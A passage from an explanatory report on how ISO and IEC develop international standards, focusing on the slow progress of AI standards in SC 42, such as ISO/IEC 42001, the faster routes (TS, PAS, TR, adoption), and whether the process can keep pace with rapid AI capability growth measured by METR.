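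The defence is that a company still has to persuade each country separately, usually against competitors doing the same. According to NIST (2008), a US government agency that voted yes, the committee that decided the American vote on OOXML had 11 members in favour and four against, with one abstaining and one not voting. The Directives also make each national body responsible for taking account of all relevant interests at home. This protection depends on the national body's own rules, and in Sweden a group of newcomers could change the outcome of the vote at a single meeting.

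The third complaint is about money and time. Reading drafts, appointing experts and sending delegates to meetings cost a poor country as much as a rich one, or more if the meetings are far away. InDiCo-Global's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* argues that absent countries "effectively accept rules they did not help shape". A country can gain influence if it invests enough. China is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), but few countries can spend on that scale.

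ISO and IEC have made meetings cheaper and easier to attend. Hosts are not allowed to charge a fee, and they should offer remote access to face-to-face meetings where practical. Organisers of online meetings should avoid times that fall between midnight and 5 a.m. for participants, and should share inconvenient times fairly. ISO's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable*, a brief written with the World Bank, points to an action plan to increase developing countries' participation between 2026 and 2030. These measures do more to reduce travel costs than to address the shortage of specialists who have time to read long drafts.

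Civil society groups have the same shortage and cannot vote. ISO has published a guide for standards bodies in developing countries on involving consumers in work on emerging technology. A European Commission expert group has a project on including more civil society organisations and small firms.

Defenders can point to ISO 26000, the standard on social responsibility, as evidence that groups without a vote can be heard. After countries approved the DIS in February 2010, the working group's leaders reviewed the views of 42 liaison organisations, including consumer and labour groups, before moving to the FDIS (ISO, 2010). The Directives do not require such a review before the final vote.

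## Why AI standards take years, and the quicker routes

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, took almost 40 months from the start of the project to publication. The dates below come from AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), an entry on a British website that follows AI standards, and from the cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).

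| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2020 | Pre-draft stage begins | 0 |
| 9 November 2022 | Draft stage begins | 26 |
| 2 January 2023 | British comments on the DIS close | 28 |
| 22 September 2023 | Date on the final text | 37 |
| 6 October 2023 | FDIS vote opens | 37 |
| 1 December 2023 | FDIS vote closes | 39 |
| 18 December 2023 | Publication | Almost 40 |

About two-thirds of this time went on producing a draft that countries could vote on. That is slow for a document whose drafters had a template. According to *New International Standard for AI Management Systems Published* (2024), from Japan's industry ministry, METI, ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same structure as ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. The pandemic may have slowed the work. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), the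 committee held six plenary meetings in a row online. It did not meet in person again until April 2023, after the draft had gone out for comment.

The last steps took more than 11 months, counting from the British deadline. The FDIS vote and publication took only about ten weeks of that, and most of the rest was spent handling comments and preparing the final text. Under the 2026 rules, the project would have had to reach the approval stage by 26 August 2023. The final text is dated four weeks later, so the project would probably have needed an extension.

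ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, in July 2022, just over four years after SC 42 first met. ChatGPT appeared that November, and SC 42 soon began an amendment on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). At its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, SC 42 gave the amendment 36 months in total, with publication due by 26 October 2026 (*Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024), which implies a start in October 2023. By June 2026 countries had finished voting on the draft, according to ISO's list of projects, and SC 42 had already registered a second amendment.

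The specification for red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, is at a much earlier stage. Experts were discussing a proposal in September 2024, and P-members were voting on it in January 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 as a planned Technical Specification, TS 42119-7. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from Germany's national body, DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, the status a project has on the day it is registered. The project has until 15 April 2028 to reach the approval stage.

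Neither ISO nor JTC 1 seems to publish a current average development time. An early circular, ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 19*, reported that the average had been falling for several years and that ISO wanted to judge committees by whether they met their own target dates. SC 42 would do badly by that measure, because in Seoul it scheduled seven documents for publication before June 2026, and only one had come out by that month.

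| Document | Target for publication | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5259-6, visualising data quality | 29 August 2025 | Published |
| TR 42109, examples of people and AI working together | 26 April 2025 | Committee draft |
| TS 17847, verification of AI systems (now TS 42119-3) | 30 July 2025 | Second draft for voting |
| ISO/IEC 23282, evaluating language systems | 5 October 2025 | Committee draft |
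| TS 22440, functional safety (three parts) | 1 April 2026 | Committee drafts |

The sample is small, and it probably overstates the usual delay because committees mostly reschedule projects that are already in difficulty. But other projects are slow too. SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to hold a ballot on guidance for human oversight of AI, and more than three years later it had only just reached the FDIS stage.

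### What causes the delay

Fixed voting periods account for only part of this time. The DIS and FDIS votes took about 20 of the 173 weeks that ISO/IEC 42001 needed. *Opplæringstrinn II*, Standard Norge's training slides on ISO's older rules, gives nine months as the shortest route to a standard. The fixed periods set a minimum, but SC 42's projects take far longer.

Repeating steps adds more time. In 2024 SC 42 held a second ballot, lasting 12 weeks, on a proposal for guidance on lightweight AI systems. Its specifications on verification and on unwanted bias each needed a second draft for voting. Under the 2026 edition, such repeats are likely for a TS, because any technical change after the vote requires another ballot.

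The best-supported cause is that SC 42 has too much work for its volunteers. A project management guide distributed by ANSI lists time and money as a challenge for the experts. In September 2024 SC 42 had more than 800 experts and 44 active projects. Over the previous year it had added 23 projects and published 12 documents, so the queue was growing. Its leaders said that training new editors was a challenge, and a year earlier they had also worried about "call fatigue" from so many meetings. At the Seoul meeting the committee still had to look for someone to edit one of its preliminary projects.

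Unsettled terms are a plausible cause of delay, but nobody seems to have measured their effect. In Seoul, SC 42 reworded the scopes of three projects. It changed one to explain that "human oversight" means human control and monitoring of AI systems, a year after the committee had agreed to hold a ballot on the subject. Another project, a report on language processing, is partly meant to sort out competing names for the same tasks.

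Some standards also depend on others that are unfinished. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes a proposed specification for testing generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text. The specification builds on the red-teaming specification and on ISO/IEC 23282, neither of which was ready in June 2026. Its writers can work from drafts of both, but they may have to revise their own text whenever those drafts change.

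Overlap between committees also takes time. In April 2024 JTC 1 was due to consider a proposal from SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, for ISO/IEC 29119-16, a standard on testing machine-learning systems. SC 42 objected that it overlapped significantly with TS 29119-11, which a joint working group of the two subcommittees was already writing. SC 42 preferred to drop the new project and add anything missing to the existing one. If JTC 1 went ahead anyway, SC 42 wanted the joint group to write the standard, and it would support SC 7 in maintaining it after publication.

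By September the joint group had planned a new series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. TS 29119-11 became Part 2, and two later parts would cover machine learning. The dispute took up meeting time, but there is no evidence that it delayed Part 2. Without the objection, users might have had two documents on the same subject.

In Seoul, SC 42 passed 33 of its 34 resolutions unanimously. The United States objected to the other one, which concerned the second ballot on lightweight AI. Six months later, in Versailles, 13 of 34 resolutions drew an objection or an abstention. Disagreements within working groups leave no public record of this kind, so they may cause more delay than the resolutions suggest.

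### Adoption in Europe

Regional adoption may add more time after a standard is published. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, approved ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) as a European standard without changes in March 2026, almost 27 months after its publication. Slovenia published its version on 7 May 2026, five years and eight months after the project began. National bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

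The formal European steps were fairly quick. Lithuania opened its public enquiry on the draft, CEN's *Information technology* (2025), on 28 November 2025, and approval came 15 weeks later, so most of the delay came before the enquiry. Companies could use the international version in the meantime, so the wait mattered mainly to those that needed a European or national standard, for example because a customer asked for one.

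### The quicker routes

A committee that does not want to wait for a full standard has several alternatives. The table shows the rules in the 2026 edition.

| Route | Decision to start | Final ballot | Majority | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | NP ballot, two-thirds of P-members | 8 weeks, P-members | Two-thirds | May contain requirements |
| PAS written by the committee | Simple majority of P-members | 8 weeks, P-members | Simple | May contain requirements, for up to six years |
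| PAS taken from an outside body | Chair's decision | 8 weeks, P-members | Simple | May contain requirements, for up to six years |
| TR | Simple majority of P-members | 8 weeks, P-members | Simple | Information only |
| Adoption of an outside document | 4-week ballot, two-thirds of P-members | 12 weeks, all national bodies | Same double test as any DIS | Full International Standard |

The first, second and fourth routes also need the usual minimum number of countries with experts.

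A Technical Specification (TS) needs neither a DIS nor an FDIS vote. With a 12-week proposal ballot and no CD, voting takes 20 weeks, compared with 38 weeks of voting and comment for a full standard. However, countries outside the committee cannot vote on it, and it has less authority than a full standard. Two specifications can offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an International Standard. A committee can publish a TS as a stopgap when it cannot resolve every technical issue in time for a full standard.

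SC 42 often uses this route. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the joint group's overview of AI testing, came out on 3 November 2025, 13 weeks after the vote on the draft closed. But a TS can also be slow, because the drafting takes as long as the experts need. The proposal ballot for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) began in October 2024, and members were still commenting on a committee draft in June 2026.

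A PAS can be much faster. If an outside organisation has already published a suitable document, the chair can start an eight-week ballot without a committee vote, and approval takes only a simple majority of the P-members voting. A PAS skips most of the scrutiny that a full standard receives. It must not conflict with an existing International Standard, but it can compete with another PAS. The older rules also let committees publish a draft as a PAS after it had failed its DIS or FDIS vote, but ISO told committees that this option would disappear. None of SC 42's projects under development in June 2026 was a PAS, which is surprising given how many urgent subjects the committee covers.

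A TR has the least force, since it cannot even make recommendations. It is useful for surveys and examples, such as SC 42's collection of more than 185 uses of AI. It can also serve as groundwork for a stronger document. SC 42 published a TR on functional safety in 2024 and is now writing the three-part TS 22440 on the same subject, which will contain requirements. A TR can still take a long time to write, as happened with the delayed report on people and AI working together.

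The new adoption process turns an outside organisation's published document into an International Standard. It replaces the fast-track procedure and JTC 1's PAS transposition, which let approved organisations submit their specifications. Despite its name, PAS transposition produced a full standard, not a PAS.

Under the new process, a committee's secretariat, a P-member or a category A liaison can propose a document from any source if the original publisher agrees. MLCommons, for example, could propose one of its benchmark specifications to SC 42. An organisation can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which requires an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority. If approved, it can submit documents itself for an initial two years. In both cases, the committee votes for four weeks on whether to start adoption, and all national bodies vote on the document for 12 weeks.

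The voting takes only 16 weeks, or 24 for a new submitter, but countries have to accept the document as it is or reject it. If the draft passes and needs no immediate changes, ISO and IEC publish it unchanged and keep the comments for a later revision. If it fails the vote or needs immediate changes, the adoption ends. The document can then go through the normal stages only if the publisher chose that option at the beginning.

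Under these rules, the failed first vote on Office Open XML would have stopped its adoption. The new process is fairer to countries that need time to study changes, but gives them less chance to improve a document that is nearly good enough.

### The pace of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. If that trend continued over the 36 months of an SC 42 standards project, the length would double ten times, making the tasks about a thousand times longer. At METR's slower March 2025 estimate of about seven months per doubling, they would still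 become about 35 times longer. Neither trend is certain to last that long, and software tasks are only part of what AI standards cover.

AI models could manage tasks about an hour long in March 2025, a month before the red-teaming project entered the work programme. By November 2026, public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tests.

A detailed test method could easily go out of date at this speed. The proposed TS 42119-8 is about systems that take a text prompt and return text. That scope fits a chatbot well but covers only part of what an AI agent does when it works for hours with other software. The drafters could widen the scope, but they would then need to write tests for more kinds of behaviour and would probably finish later. The red-teaming project avoids some of this problem because it is meant to provide guidance for every type of AI system,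 whatever the technology. But general guidance may not show testers which attacks to try on the latest models.

Defenders of the slow process can reply that some parts of AI change more slowly than others. A company needs clear responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits whichever model it uses, and 42001 covers these. CEN and CENELEC adopted its text unchanged in 2026, so they evidently thought it was still good enough. The two amendments to 22989 suggest that terminology becomes outdated faster, but most basic definitions should outlast any particular model.

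I find this reply convincing for management standards, though they last partly because they leave so much out. According to its introduction, 42001 avoids specific guidance on management processes, and organisations choose their own methods for many of the details. A company could therefore follow the standard and still test its systems with outdated methods. For the tests themselves, a short-lived PAS may be more useful than a full standard published three years later.
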